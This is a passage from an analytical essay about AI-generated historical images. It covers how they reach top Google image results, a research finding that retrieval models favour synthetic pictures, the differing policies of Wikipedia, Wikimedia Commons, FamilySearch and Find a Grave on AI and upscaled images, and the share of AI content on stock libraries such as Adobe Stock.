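Critics reply that faking used to be hard work. Appert needed actors, a studio and skill with a brush, and Handy needed his uncle's negatives. As recently as 2023, Habgood-Coote argued that a convincing deepfake took technical knowledge and considerable computing power, but that argument is now weaker. Teeuwisse now says she needs longer to debunk a video than its makers need to produce it. In 2024 she still trusted her ability to recognise AI by eye, but she found that the Chloe videos were no longer easy to identify.

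Forgers can also fake the supporting evidence. *The Spectre of AI-Generated Historical Documents*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, asks what will happen to research when AI can produce entire documents that look authentic. A fake photograph could then come with a matching letter and newspaper report. Historians would have to trace these as well, though they can easily check a newspaper report if libraries hold that day's edition.

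Checking is also getting faster. *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* (Nield, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model took 22 minutes to name the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, a problem experts had called "almost impossible". This is one success with a genuine object, and it does not show that AI can expose fakes as quickly. More importantly, historians need to check only the pictures they want to use. The effort of checking therefore weakens the case only slightly for professional historians. It weakens the case much more for fact-checkers, who cannot choose what the public sees, and for people who make careful history videos. 404 Media describes automated videos drowning out YouTube work that takes historians weeks or months.

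The case for declared re-creations also depends on the label staying with the picture. DW notes that people often remove the watermarks from AI videos, and older fakes can lose their labels too. The Library of Congress's catalogue record for Handy's print, *General Grant at City Point*, identifies it as a montage, but anyone can copy the picture without the note. A lost label matters most for periods that had cameras, and Meyer, the media scholar, told DW that fakes of the Nazi era could displace authentic documents. The objection therefore holds for roughly the past 180 years, but mostly not for earlier periods.

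The hardest objection to answer is that most viewers are not historians. Few people know how many stars Grant wore in 1864, and fewer will search for a negative. Even a prominent label may not be enough. ¡Hola! reports that people ask under every Chloe video whether it is real. Exposing a fake does not always help either, because people's existing beliefs are hard to change, as Epoch Magazine observes of older forgeries.

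Habgood-Coote proposes rebuilding the rules that make pictures trustworthy, as newspapers did. But newspapers took decades, and they could dismiss a photographer who cheated. The owner of an anonymous Facebook page has no professional reputation to lose, and may earn more by posting fakes. Historians' ability to reject a fake does little to help the people who see it on such a page, or the many bloggers, family historians and encyclopedia volunteers who write about the past without formal training. Other people, including historians, often start their research on pages these writers produce.

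## How synthetic images reach search results

Many people reach such pages through a search engine. In *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) mention two surveys they ran in one European country, where the three most common sources of historical information were search engines, TV shows and online encyclopedias. Between 2023 and 2025, Google placed synthetic pictures at the top of its results for four famous painters, a singer and one of the best-known photographs of the twentieth century. In at least four of these six cases, the source page made clear that the picture was AI-generated. No one seems to have published figures on how common such results are.

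### How a search engine chooses a picture

A search engine first has to work out what each picture shows, and it gets much of this from the words nearby. In its guide for website owners, Google says it uses the content of the page, including captions and image titles. It also uses alt text, a written description that site owners attach to a picture for people who cannot see it. Google says the file name gives only "very light clues". *Advanced image SEO*, from the trade publication Search Engine Land, lists links to the image as another source of information and warns that captions and alt text are often missing.

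Google therefore analyses the pixels as well. Edwards (2018), then engineering director of Google Images, wrote in *Making visual content more useful in Search* that Google's software could recognise hundreds of millions of concepts, so that a picture of a tiger might produce "feline", "animal" and "big cat". *What Google sees in an image*, published in November 2026 by the search consultancy RESONEO, examined the labels that Google's vision software had attached to 67,499 pictures generated by Gemini. Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1. One picture of hiking boots in the snow scored 0.99 for "footwear" and 0.95 for "photograph", although Gemini had generated it.

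Many pictures fit a query, so the engine also has to rank them. Edwards wrote that Google had given more weight to the authority of the page a picture appears on. It also favoured recently updated pages, and pages where the picture was central and near the top. Google does not publish the weights, and they have probably changed since 2018.

Suppose someone searches for "market day 1910". A town archive has scanned a genuine print, but the scan is faint, its file name is a catalogue number, and it sits at the bottom of a page that no one has updated for years. A synthetic market scene, captioned "Market day, 1910", fills the top of a new post on a popular site. The synthetic scene does better on almost every clue. It is probably sharper too, and Google tells site owners that sharp images are more likely to attract clicks.

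A picture accurately labeled as synthetic can lose that label in search results even if nobody reposts it. The label may be in the second paragraph of an article, or in the name of a forum where every picture is synthetic. Google's choice of a preview image is "completely automated", and the results page shows the picture without its surrounding text. A searcher who doesn't click through may see only the picture, a page title and the name of a website.

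### Edward Hopper and Johannes Vermeer

In May 2023, the main picture in Google's results for "Edward Hopper" showed a woman in a red dress looking out of a window. According to Futurism's *Top Google Result for "Edward Hopper" an AI-Generated Fake* (2023), the illustrator Penny Neville-Lee noticed that it was synthetic. The woman's forearm and hand were badly distorted. The picture came from Creative Fabrica, an art-sharing website with its own image generator, and the page displayed the prompt "a woman looking outside the window by Edward Hopper."

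The prompt looks much like a museum's description of a real Hopper painting to a program that reads captions. It should have warned people that the picture was synthetic, but it may have helped the picture reach the top of the search results. Google told Futurism that its systems "might not always select the best images", whether or not AI had produced them, and pointed out that the picture had a source label. It then replaced the fake with a photograph of Hopper.

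A few weeks later, an AI-generated picture also became Google's main image for "Johannes Vermeer". The Mauritshuis museum in The Hague had lent out *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and was showing fan-made versions in its place, including one with glowing earrings that Julian van Dieken had made with AI. In March, the art magazine Hyperallergic covered the resulting controversy under the headline "Museum Under Fire for Showing AI Version of Vermeer Masterpiece". Google took the picture from that article, as Futurism's *Google's Top Result for "Johannes Vermeer" Is an AI-Generated Version* (2023) reported.

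This is the clearest example of a lost label, because the label was in the headline. Neither van Dieken nor Hyperallergic had misled anyone. Google repeated that its systems could choose badly and said it was introducing tools to help people judge images, including labels for AI images. According to IPTC (2023), the body behind a widely used metadata standard, Google had promised that same month to put identifying metadata in every image from its own generators. That promise did not cover images made with other companies' tools.

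### The Tank Man "selfie"

In June 1989, the photographer Jeff Widener took a picture of an unidentified man standing in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing. In September 2023, people who searched Google for "tank man" first saw a picture of the man taking a selfie. Its route to the top is fairly well documented:

1. Around March 2023, a Reddit user posted the picture to r/Midjourney, the site's Midjourney forum. The first comment was a joke in the man's voice about feeling brave.
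2. Google's software indexed the discussion and connected the picture with the search term "tank man".
3. The picture entered the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and events. Google uses this database to fill the information panels in its results.
4. About six months after the original post, the selfie was appearing above Widener's photograph in an ordinary search.
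5. The news site 404 Media asked Google about it, and by 21 September the company had removed the picture from the Knowledge Graph and the panels.

404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated* (2023) could not explain why Google's systems had shown the selfie first. The criteria Edwards described offer a plausible explanation, since the picture was the main content of a fairly new page on a very large website. Google's guidance at the time did not ban AI content from search results and aimed to reward quality "rather than how content is produced". The company removed the selfie under a stricter policy for information panels, which bars inaccurate content on subjects of public interest.

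A user posted the AI image of Tank Man to a forum specifically for AI art. When someone accused the user of spreading misinformation, the user told them to "take it up with Google", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square’s Tank Man Rises to the Top*.

### Later cases

On 27 November 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, reported that the main picture in Google's results for the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole was synthetic. It came from a four-month-old post on the same Midjourney forum, according to PetaPixel's *Google Search for Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Returns AI Images* (2023). The picture showed him on a beach with a guitar, though he was famous for playing the ukulele. Digital Trends noticed a missing finger and found nothing in the results indicating that the picture was AI-generated. PetaPixel's article includes no response from Google.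 This happened two months after the Tank Man case, so Google had apparently removed one picture without changing how its systems treated the forum.

In 2024, 404 Media reported in *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* that a Google search for the painter Hieronymus Bosch produced a row of pictures, the first and largest of which was a synthetic version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. Pictures of the real painting came after it. The fake came from what 404 Media called an "AI slop blog", meaning a site filled with low-quality generated material.

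On 20 March 2025, a user of X posted a screenshot in which the first image for "Vincent Van Gogh" was a realistic synthetic face modelled on his self-portraits. The Daily Dot's *The top search image result for Van Gogh is AI-generated* (2025) traced the image to an article in the Spanish publication El Correo. The Daily Dot's reporter repeated the search and got the same result, with two genuine self-portraits in second and third place. The Daily Dot article gives no response from Google. The picture resembled a photograph of the artist, whereas the false Hopper imitated the artist's work. Van Gogh left many self-portraits but hardly any photographs, so a viewer has little to compare it with.

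No case from 2026 seems to be as well documented as these six. Google may have become better at keeping synthetic pictures out of the top position, people may no longer notice them, or journalists may no longer consider them news. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Image Search Down Ranking AI Images?* discussed claims that Google had started to rank synthetic images lower, but the evidence was thin. The editor uses AI pictures at the top of almost all his articles, and his traffic chart showed no drop.

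### Invisible relevance bias

Misleading words on web pages could explain all the cases above. Another possible cause is software that matches a query directly to an image's pixels. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Invisible Relevance Bias* that this kind of software tends to rank synthetic images above real ones that fit the query at least as well.

Many of these programs turn the query into a list of numbers, t, and each picture into another list, r. They then multiply the lists together, position by position, and add up the results:

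score = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and a photograph is (0.7, 0.5), the score is 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. The program ranks the pictures by score.

To test for bias, Xu and colleagues needed pairs of real and synthetic pictures with the same content. They started with two standard collections of everyday photographs, Flickr30k and MSCOCO, in which every photograph has five captions. For each photograph, a chatbot merged the captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion XL generated several pictures from it. The researchers kept the picture that another model scored as most similar to the photograph, and put both in the same collection.

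Five people then compared each real photograph with its synthetic twin for relevance. For Flickr30k, they judged the real photograph more relevant in 46% of cases, the synthetic one in 14%, and the two equal in the rest. The results for MSCOCO were similar. An unbiased program should therefore have ranked the real photographs first at least as often as the synthetic ones. The table shows how often each of six programs ranked the correct photograph or its twin first.

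| Program | Flickr30k: real first | Flickr30k: synthetic first | MSCOCO: real first | MSCOCO: synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26% | 32% | 19% | 22% |
| NAAF | 22% | 28% | 17% | 18% |
| FLAVA | 9% | 61% | 21% | 44% |
| ALIGN | 36% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| BEIT-3 | 40% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| ViLT | 29% | 33% | 27% | 30% |

Most of the programs favoured the synthetic pictures, but by very different amounts. FLAVA's preference was enormous, while BEIT-3 had almost none for first place. To compare programs, the researchers used a relative gap:

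gap = 2 × (real − synthetic) ÷ (real + synthetic) × 100%

For ALIGN on MSCOCO, the unrounded figures are 30.70 and 34.76, a gap of about −12%. A negative gap means synthetic pictures did better. The gaps were usually smaller when the researchers counted the first three or five results instead of only the first.

Xu and colleagues also replaced part of VSE's training data with synthetic pictures, keeping the total number the same. The larger the synthetic share, the more the program favoured synthetic pictures, and the worse it became at finding real ones. They warn of a cycle in which synthetic pictures rank higher, so more of them enter the training data of later search programs, which then rank them higher still.

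Their explanation is that synthetic pictures share a pattern that people cannot see but the software detects. In the example above, suppose this pattern adds 0.1 to the first number of every synthetic picture. The photograph's twin becomes (0.8, 0.5) and scores 0.94 instead of 0.86, although it shows the same thing. To test this, the researchers estimated the shift and added it to the numbers for real photographs. VSE's gap on Flickr30k moved from −10% to +18%, which put the real photographs ahead. This is good evidence for a shared shift, but it does not identify what in the pictures causes it.

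The researchers also reduced the bias by retraining VSE with a penalty for scoring a synthetic twin above its photograph. Applying the penalty to half of such cases, chosen at random, shrank the gap on MSCOCO from about −14% to −1% and made the program better at finding real photographs. Applying it in every case pushed synthetic pictures far down the ranking.

*Generative Ghost* (2025) later found a similar preference in video search, where generated videos ranked near the top. The preference again grew with their share of the training data, and it came partly from how the videos look and partly from how they change over time. Research on text had started earlier, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines when during training the preference for generated text appears.

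Google's search engine may not have the same bias. Xu and colleagues did not test it, and it also uses a page's text and authority, either of which could outweigh a small difference in the pixel score. They used one generator, now several years old, and everyday scenes rather than historical photographs. The near-zero result for BEIT-3 shows that the bias is not inevitable. But a search company would have to test for it, because nobody could see it by looking at the pictures.

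### Generated pictures inside Google Search

On 14 July 2026, Kellett (2026) announced a new home page for Google Images in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, starting with signed-in desktop users in the United States. The old page was little more than a search box. The new one has a gallery of pictures from across the web below the search bar, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google selects the pictures to suit each user's interests and updates them in real time, so someone who often looks at old photographs could now come across an archival-style image without searching. Kellett does not mention whether the gallery leaves out synthetic images.

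The same announcement brought image generation into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above many search results. Users can describe a picture for Google's Nano Banana model to generate. In August, some users also saw generated illustrations they had not requested. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) reports a complaint from the publisher of the recipe site Inspired Taste, who had searched for the site's spaghetti squash recipe and found cartoons of the steps. The publisher worried that readers would think the cartoons came from one of the websites cited in the summary.

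Google said this was a small experiment and ended it within days. In November, *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that AI Overviews were generating pictures again for some users. Schwartz described this as the return of a paused test, but he also quotes Google's Robby Stein, who distinguished the experiment that ended in August from the Nano Banana feature, which Stein said responds only when a user explicitly asks for an image.

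Someone who asks Google what markets were like in 1910 and receives an unrequested illustration could easily mistake it for a photograph from the web. A person who asks Google to draw the market knows the image is generated, but someone who later sees a copy may not. The reported August example was a set of recipe cartoons, and there is no documented case of Google illustrating a historical answer without being asked.

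### The missing count

Researchers have measured generated text on the web much better than generated pictures in image search. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated text in August 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by AI search tools were AI-generated. Neither figure measures the share of synthetic pictures in Google Images.

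The closest measurement comes from social media. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland over a few days in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained synthetic imagery, and only about half of those had an AI label. On Instagram, just 13 posts contained synthetic imagery. One of the hashtags was #history, but the overall figure also covers subjects such as health and Donald Trump. The two platforms differed widely, which is a good reason not to apply either result to Google.

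The Google cases cannot fill this gap, since people found them by chance and shared them because they were surprising. Even if only one search in ten thousand put a synthetic picture first, so many people use Google that someone would soon take a screenshot of one, and it would look as alarming as if the rate were one in ten. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren't Happy* (2024) reported that a screenshot widely shared in October 2024 showed only four real pictures among 15 results for "baby peacock". Results for that one search are very weak evidence about searches in general.

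These cases include only fakes that someone caught, as do museum exhibitions of older fakes. People noticed the distorted hand in the false Hopper, the glowing earrings in the false Vermeer and the missing finger in the synthetic image of Kamakawiwoʻole, but a picture without such mistakes could stay at the top of search results for months.

Even an accurate screenshot of search results may show something that few other people see, because search engines adjust results to a user's location and history and sometimes shuffle them at random. To account for this, *Algorithmic Auditing the Holocaust and Search Engine Bias* used 200 automated users, all searching for "Holocaust" on six search engines at the same time in February 2020. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova later collected 4,381 Google image results for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims". They translated the terms into local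 languages, simulated searches from 35 places with a clean browser each time, and found that the pictures varied by location.

They were studying how Google portrays victims, so they did not count synthetic images, but a similar sample could be used to count them. Deciding which of several thousand old-looking pictures are synthetic would be harder than collecting the sample. Researchers could trace a few hundred to an archive or a photographer, and would have to report the rest as unknown.

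## Encyclopedias and family-history sites

On encyclopedias and family-history sites, a person adds each picture, and other users can remove it. Volunteers do most of this work, and they have not agreed on how to handle synthetic images. Wikimedia Commons, the media library shared by all the language editions of Wikipedia, accepts synthetic images that have an educational use. English and German Wikipedia mostly refuse them. FamilySearch, a large free genealogy site, seems to have no written rule about AI. The most disagreement is over genuine old photographs that someone has tried to improve with AI.

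### What Wikimedia Commons accepts

Wikimedia Commons serves many communities with different rules, so its own rule is loose. Its guideline, *AI-generated media*, requires a file to be "realistically useful for an educational purpose", not just pretty or interesting. Uploaders must put AI images in separate categories, including one for misgenerated body parts.

Volunteers started the Wikimedia Commons page on AI files in 2022 and voted to make it an official guideline in June 2024. In their discussion, archived in *Village pump/Proposals/Archive/2024/06* (2024), one editor complained that the page dealt mainly with whether AI files were legal, not whether they belonged on Commons. The draft expected uploaders to publish their prompts. Others objected that many popular generators don't show users the final prompt, so the guideline now only encourages them to.

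An editor called Jmabel defended publishing prompts because a prompt shows whether the maker asked for a particular subject or someone decided afterwards that the picture looked like it. This matters to historians because, for example, someone could easily label a generated picture of a man in a wig as a minor eighteenth-century composer who left no portrait.

Wikimedia Commons' *Project scope* (2023) records an earlier argument among editors over such a case, in December 2023. Someone had used Bing Image Creator to make medieval scenes featuring a woman who resembled Giovanna IV of Naples, and Commons had deleted them. The user Prototyperspective objected that the files were clearly marked as AI art and showed how AI could depict people of whom few contemporary images survive (only one, in this case). Jmabel replied that the monarch had six fingers and that her likeness was "based-on-roughly-nothing".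 Jmabel put support for deletion at about 80%, which Prototyperspective said amounted to three votes and an administrator.

The dispute was partly about another Commons rule. Commons normally keeps any file used in an article on a Wikimedia project, even a poor one, because Commons does not overrule other projects. Critics accused Prototyperspective of adding disputed pictures to other projects to save them from deletion, which Prototyperspective denied. Several editors said that only good-faith use should count.

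This rule is sensible for a shared library, but it gives the least supervised projects a lot of influence. In July 2024 another editor described a hypothetical bad photograph in an obscure article on the Latin Wikipedia, which has too few active volunteers to notice it. A synthetic portrait could stay up in the same way, and any other edition could then copy it from Commons.

### English and German Wikipedia

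English Wikipedia's editors held three discussions about AI images in 2025, and Wikipedia's draft guideline on AI image use quotes the conclusions. Editors reached a "clear consensus" against using AI images to depict living people. They also generally opposed AI-generated medical images, but left more room for exceptions. The third discussion produced the general rule that articles should not use most images generated wholly by AI. The obvious exceptions are articles about AI or about well-known AI images. Editors objected especially strongly to pictures of named people, which would include most historical portraits.

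Wikipedia's draft guideline on AI image use would have gone further than the general rule. It counted a human-made picture as AI-generated if AI had added new details, and it applied even when no other image of the subject was available. Editors have since marked the draft as inactive. The general rule, however, was part of English Wikipedia's image policy by November 2025, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a list from volunteers who look for AI material on the site.

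German Wikipedia adopted its rule on AI-generated content after a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The rule mostly concerns text, but The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that editors may use AI images only in exceptional cases and after discussion, for example in an article about image generators. Editors may never use AI images to replace missing photographs, such as portraits.

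The vote was 208 to 108, or 65.8% in favor. That was three votes short of the two-thirds majority that some opponents had argued such a large change should need. heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* set out the arguments shortly before voting closed. Supporters thought that "By humans, for humans" could become a mark of quality. Opponents said that editors had no reliable way to prove that someone had used AI, and that the result should matter rather than how someone made it.

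The opponents have a point about proof, since a ban cannot be enforced against a picture that nobody recognises as synthetic. Their other argument may work for text, because a reader can check a paragraph against its sources. It works badly for portraits, because nobody can judge whether a generated face is a good result without knowing what the person looked like.

### The survey of December 2023

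*WikiProject AI Cleanup/AI images in non-AI contexts* (2023) reports that on 7 December 2023, the project's volunteers checked all 2,361 files in Commons' categories for AI-generated images and found only five Wikipedia articles that used any of them for something other than explaining AI. The volunteers removed three images from an article on chemotactic drug-targeting and one from an article on pastoral science fiction. They kept a picture of Listenbourg, a country invented as an internet joke, because the article was partly about how people had used AI to depict it.

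In one case that did involve history, the volunteers removed an AI image from the article on Darul Uloom Deoband, an Islamic seminary founded in India in the nineteenth century. They thought readers could mistake the image for "a contemporary artwork", and it was also anatomically wrong and added little to the article.

The survey found only five articles, but it started from files that someone had already labelled as AI. It would have missed a synthetic street scene uploaded as a genuine photograph of 1910, which is the kind of file most likely to mislead a reader. The count is also three years old, and no one seems to have published a later one. Repeating it would be fairly easy because Commons tracks which pages use each file, but counting the unlabelled images would be much harder.

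### A suggestion from the Wikipedia app

Even a labelled image can get past English Wikipedia's rule. In April 2026, staff recorded a fault in the Wikipedia app's feature that suggests pictures from Commons to people editing articles. A user had accepted a suggestion and added an AI-generated image to an English article, assuming it was acceptable because other language editions had it, according to the public fault report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Image Suggestions uses AI-generated images from Commons when adding images* (2026).

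The picture reached the English article in four steps:

1. Commons hosted the file, as its guideline allows.
2. Another language edition, which permitted the image, used it in its own version of the article.
3. The suggestion software found the image there and offered it for the English article.
4. The user accepted it.

The English rule applied only at the last step, and the app did not point it out to users. The same software also supplies pictures for a task designed for new editors, who are the least likely to know the rule.

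When a manager asked whether the software could easily leave out AI images, an engineer replied, "not easy". The usual AI tag is in the text of each file's page, so the software would have to read that text. Uploaders can also omit the tag, and a filter would have to apply only to the editions that want one. Another participant noticed that this file also had a machine-readable statement, added by hand, that the image was AI-generated. A filter that used such statements would have stopped this picture, though not an unlabelled one. The fault was still open in May 2026.

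This is only one reported case, and the record includes no estimate of how many others there were. But the same thing could happen with other files, because files can move freely between Wikimedia's projects and a project's decision to reject a file applies only to that project.

### FamilySearch and Find a Grave

Genealogy sites have a similar problem with shared pages. FamilySearch, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, has one family tree for all its users. Distant cousins who have never met can add pictures to the same ancestor's page.

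On 29 June 2026, in *Please ban AI generated images*, the user JonoT asked the site to prohibit AI images after finding AI versions of a family photograph attached to ancestors. JonoT complained that the software had slightly changed the people's hair, clothes and faces as well as colouring the photograph, and wrote, "A real photograph is evidence of a real moment". Another user noticed that the AI had removed the studio background, which can be informative.

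A moderator called sc woz replied that FamilySearch already barred users from uploading AI-modified images as photographs, but let them include the images in Stories, a part of the site that allows creative material. The moderator explained that later users often treat even labelled images as proof, that copies spread without their context, and that FamilySearch's agreements require authentic representations of the original items. But the moderator was giving a personal opinion, "not necessarily that of FamilySearch".

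Adrian Bruce, another user, asked what restriction this was. FamilySearch's published rules, *Upload Guidelines and Policies* (2017), predate modern image generators, and Bruce pointed out that they never mention AI. The closest rule forbids edits that make a photograph "inaccurate, false, or misleading". FamilySearch may have an unpublished rule, or the moderator may have been describing how the old one should work. Bruce was tempted to leave the wording unchanged, since the Soviet Union removed people from photographs without AI.

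Find a Grave, where users create memorial pages for the dead, bans "AI-generated or digitally created images." This clearly covers a face invented from a prompt, but it is less clear whether it covers a genuine photograph that someone has altered.

A dispute of this kind came up in October 2026. In *Episode 269* of a podcast about old photographs, Taylor (2026) interviewed a professional genealogist from Minneapolis. A stranger had used AI to dramatically alter photographs of her grandparents and had uploaded them to Find a Grave, where any member may add up to five photographs to a memorial. The genealogist could tell that the pictures were wrong because she knew her grandparents' faces, but a great-grandchild who finds the pages in fifty years probably won't be able to.

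### Sharpening and colouring

People disagree about edits that fall between removing a speck of dust, which few object to, and putting an ancestor's name on a wholly invented face, which few genealogists would defend. Bruce argued on the FamilySearch forum that a ban on AI would be hard to apply, because people who clean up a photograph on a website often don't know whether the site uses AI. JonoT answered that generative AI recreates every pixel, whereas an ordinary photo editor can change one small area. Bruce replied that some AI tools, such as Adobe's Generative Fill, can also be confined to one area, so both are probably right about different tools.

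Alan E. Brown, an administrator on the forum, proposed judging the change instead of the tool. He would allow users to remove dust, creases, tears and water stains, since these were not part of the original picture. He would forbid anything "imaginative", including added colour, new facial expressions and extra people. Bruce was also willing to ban colouring of any kind because it "has to be speculation". Brown's test is better than asking whether someone used AI, but it can be hard to apply when a scratch covers a detail. Wikimedia Commons' *Upscaling* points out that the software then has to invent what was underneath.

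Upscaling increases the number of pixels in an image, and AI tools do this partly by guessing at details. The Commons page compares a 1938 newspaper photograph of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum with two AI-upscaled versions. One version removed what may be a ring and a thin bracelet, and the other removed what may be a second bracelet. The two versions also differ in the shape of her nose, the colour of her eyes and the direction of her gaze. In other pictures, AI has turned the flagpoles of nineteenth-century cities into television aerials.

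Comparing two versions in this way is a simple test that any family historian could use. Where the versions disagree, at least one includes invented detail. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two programs trained on similar pictures could make the same mistake.

Upscaling is a particular problem for faces. CAPipedia's *Template:Upscaled images/doc*, which reproduces English Wikipedia's instructions for a warning label, describes portraits with invented detail in the eyes, nose and mouth but almost unchanged clothes. The sharpness can also mislead readers about how good photographs were at the time. During the 2024 debate on Commons, the editor Belbury argued that strongly upscaling a blurry portrait amounts to generating a new face, using the old photograph in place of a written prompt. The editors still left altered photographs out of the AI guideline because they wanted it to cover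 only generated images.

Commons now deals with upscaling separately and generally refuses it, except when another Wikimedia project uses the image or the original is unavailable. English Wikipedia's style manual also discourages AI upscaling, although under Wikipedia's AI guidelines it may be appropriate "depending on context". *Protecting Trust in Historical Images* (2025), a position statement from the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy, covers both generated images and "photo restoration".

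The most promising compromise is to keep both versions. When Commons accepts an upscaled image, it asks for the original as a separate file, with a prominent link between the two. The FamilySearch moderator suggested something similar, with a clear label on the AI version. Relatives could then enjoy the sharper picture without losing the evidence. Keeping both does not help once someone copies only the sharper picture to another site, and it works only if the original survives. An encyclopedia editor can often recover the original from the uploader's cited source, but a family photograph may have existed only as a single print.

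### People who were never photographed

When a person left no portrait, there is no original to keep beside a generated one, but some editors still see a use for generated portraits. On Wikipedia's talk page on computer-generated content (2023), the editor Pharos supported AI portraits "in some limited cases", if people selected them carefully and they looked like illustrations. Pharos compared them to Drawtober, a portrait-drawing project on French Wikipedia, and thought photorealistic images of people would probably be inappropriate because they could mislead readers. Another editor, Prototyperspective, noted that paintings can be inaccurate too. Encyclopedias use paintings of historical figures by artists who never saw their subjects.

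The distinction between illustrations and photographs works reasonably well for someone who died in 1900, since a modern-looking drawing is not presented as a record of the face. It works much less well for someone who died in 1650, before photography, because a generated painting or engraving could look exactly like the missing primary source. An illustration of an early subject would therefore have to look obviously modern or carry a label that stays with it.

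The German rule avoids these judgements by banning all AI substitutes for missing portraits. Some biographies will therefore have no picture, but readers can at least tell from the empty space that the encyclopedia has no portrait.

On the FamilySearch forum, Bruce asked why he should dislike AI pictures more than a genuine First World War photograph he had seen attached to someone who died in the 1880s. Both are equally misleading to a reader who wants to know what the ancestor looked like, but the photograph still shows a real soldier. Readers can spot the error from his uniform, and someone may eventually identify him and move the picture to the right page. A generated portrait cannot be reassigned this way because the person in it never existed.

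## Stock libraries and picture agencies

Publishers, textbook makers and film-makers often license pictures instead of commissioning new ones. Stock libraries sell them general-purpose pictures that almost anyone can upload. Picture agencies supply news and historical photographs from sources they have vetted. Almost half of the items on Adobe Stock, one of the largest stock libraries, are AI-generated, while the German agencies that have disclosed their holdings have almost none. But vetting can fail. In March 2026 the largest Dutch news agency withdrew about a thousand photographs of Iran after concluding that some were not authentic.

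### What a customer knows about a stock picture

A contributor to a stock library uploads a picture, adds a title and keywords, and earns a share of the fee when customers license it. According to Adobe's *How customers can use your content*, customers don't need a separate licence for each use, and may put the pictures in publications, advertisements, software and social media posts. One picture can therefore appear in many places, and the people who use it don't need to contact whoever made it.

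The Forward's *Fake images of the war in Israel and Gaza* reports that Getty Images spends weeks reviewing the portfolios and credentials of its news photographers for its editorial photography. By contrast, a textbook editor who finds a picture of a 1910 street market in a stock library typically has only a contributor's name and a caption as provenance. If the caption is wrong, the editor may have no practical way to find out.

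### How many AI images are on sale

The blogger Robert Kneschke has tracked the number of AI images on Adobe Stock since 2023. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* reports that he counted 8.5 million in May 2023, or 2.5% of the collection. By April 2025 there were 313 million AI images and 342 million photographs. Adobe disputed the percentage, but the article gives no alternative figure from the company.

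*Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026), a survey of the German picture trade, gives a more recent count. Bauernschmitt, a professor at the Hochschule Hannover, took the figures for the three big libraries from their websites on 9 March 2026. The German agencies reported their own holdings for 2025.

| Library | Items | AI-generated items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | 894.4 million | 432.5 million | 48% |
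| Shutterstock | 542.9 million | 9.1 million | 1.7% |
| Getty Images | 273.3 million | none | 0% |
| 12 German agencies | 20.7 million | 3,050 | 0.015% |

Adobe Stock's AI images seem to be increasing more slowly than before. The two counts imply that Adobe added about 11 million a month between April 2025 and March 2026, whereas Kneschke reported that it accepted over 29 million a month in early 2025. Adobe introduced upload limits in May 2025, which may explain the difference. However, the two men probably didn't count the same kinds of item. The number of items not marked as AI grew by only about 10 million in the two years before April 2025, then apparently by 120 million in the next eleven months. The claim that AI images make up roughly half of the collection is better supported than any trend.

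Much less of this material seems to reach publications. Picture buyers told Bauernschmitt that AI images made up 1.7% of the pictures they published in 2025, up from 1.1% the year before. Seven of the agencies he surveyed reported how many pictures they had licensed, and none of those pictures were AI-generated. In June 2023 an analytics company found that AI images on Adobe Stock earned four and a half times as much per image as photographs, but about fifty times as many AI images now compete for customers. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these images imitate old photographs or period art.

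### What each library allows

Adobe accepts AI images if the contributor ticks a box marked "Created using generative AI tools". Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, forbid contributors to use the names of artists or real people in prompts, titles or keywords. They also forbid descriptions implying that a picture shows "an actual newsworthy event". An AI image titled "Market day, 1910" would apparently comply with these rules, since the title names nobody and describes an ordinary day. Contributors are also not allowed to depict subjects or locations in ways that may confuse customers, but a moderator would have to decide that this rule applied.

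Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ* tells contributors to submit AI images as "photos" if they look as though someone could have taken them with a camera. A customer who searches for photos can therefore get AI images unless they also exclude AI images from the search. Adobe keeps AI images out of its Illustrative Editorial collection, which is meant to show real brands as they appear in the physical world.

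The rules on period art are less clear. The FAQ bars the names of artists whose work is still in copyright, so Rembrandt's name would be allowed. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in September 2026, bars artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" more generally, with some exceptions.

Edited photographs are a bigger gap in labelling for anyone who needs evidence. Adobe asks for an AI label if someone uses AI to add a new person or recolour the main subject, but does not require one if they use it to extend the background or remove "distracting objects or people". This is reasonable for a beach photograph in a holiday advertisement, but a contributor could also take a real street scene from 1910, remove a bystander, invent more of the street on either side, and sell the result without an AI label.

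Customers can also alter pictures. In April 2026 Adobe added tools to the Adobe Stock site that can change the colour of clothes, add elements, shift the time of day or turn a still picture into a five-second video (Adobe, 2026). A picture that was a genuine photograph when Adobe accepted it may therefore be partly synthetic when a reader sees it.

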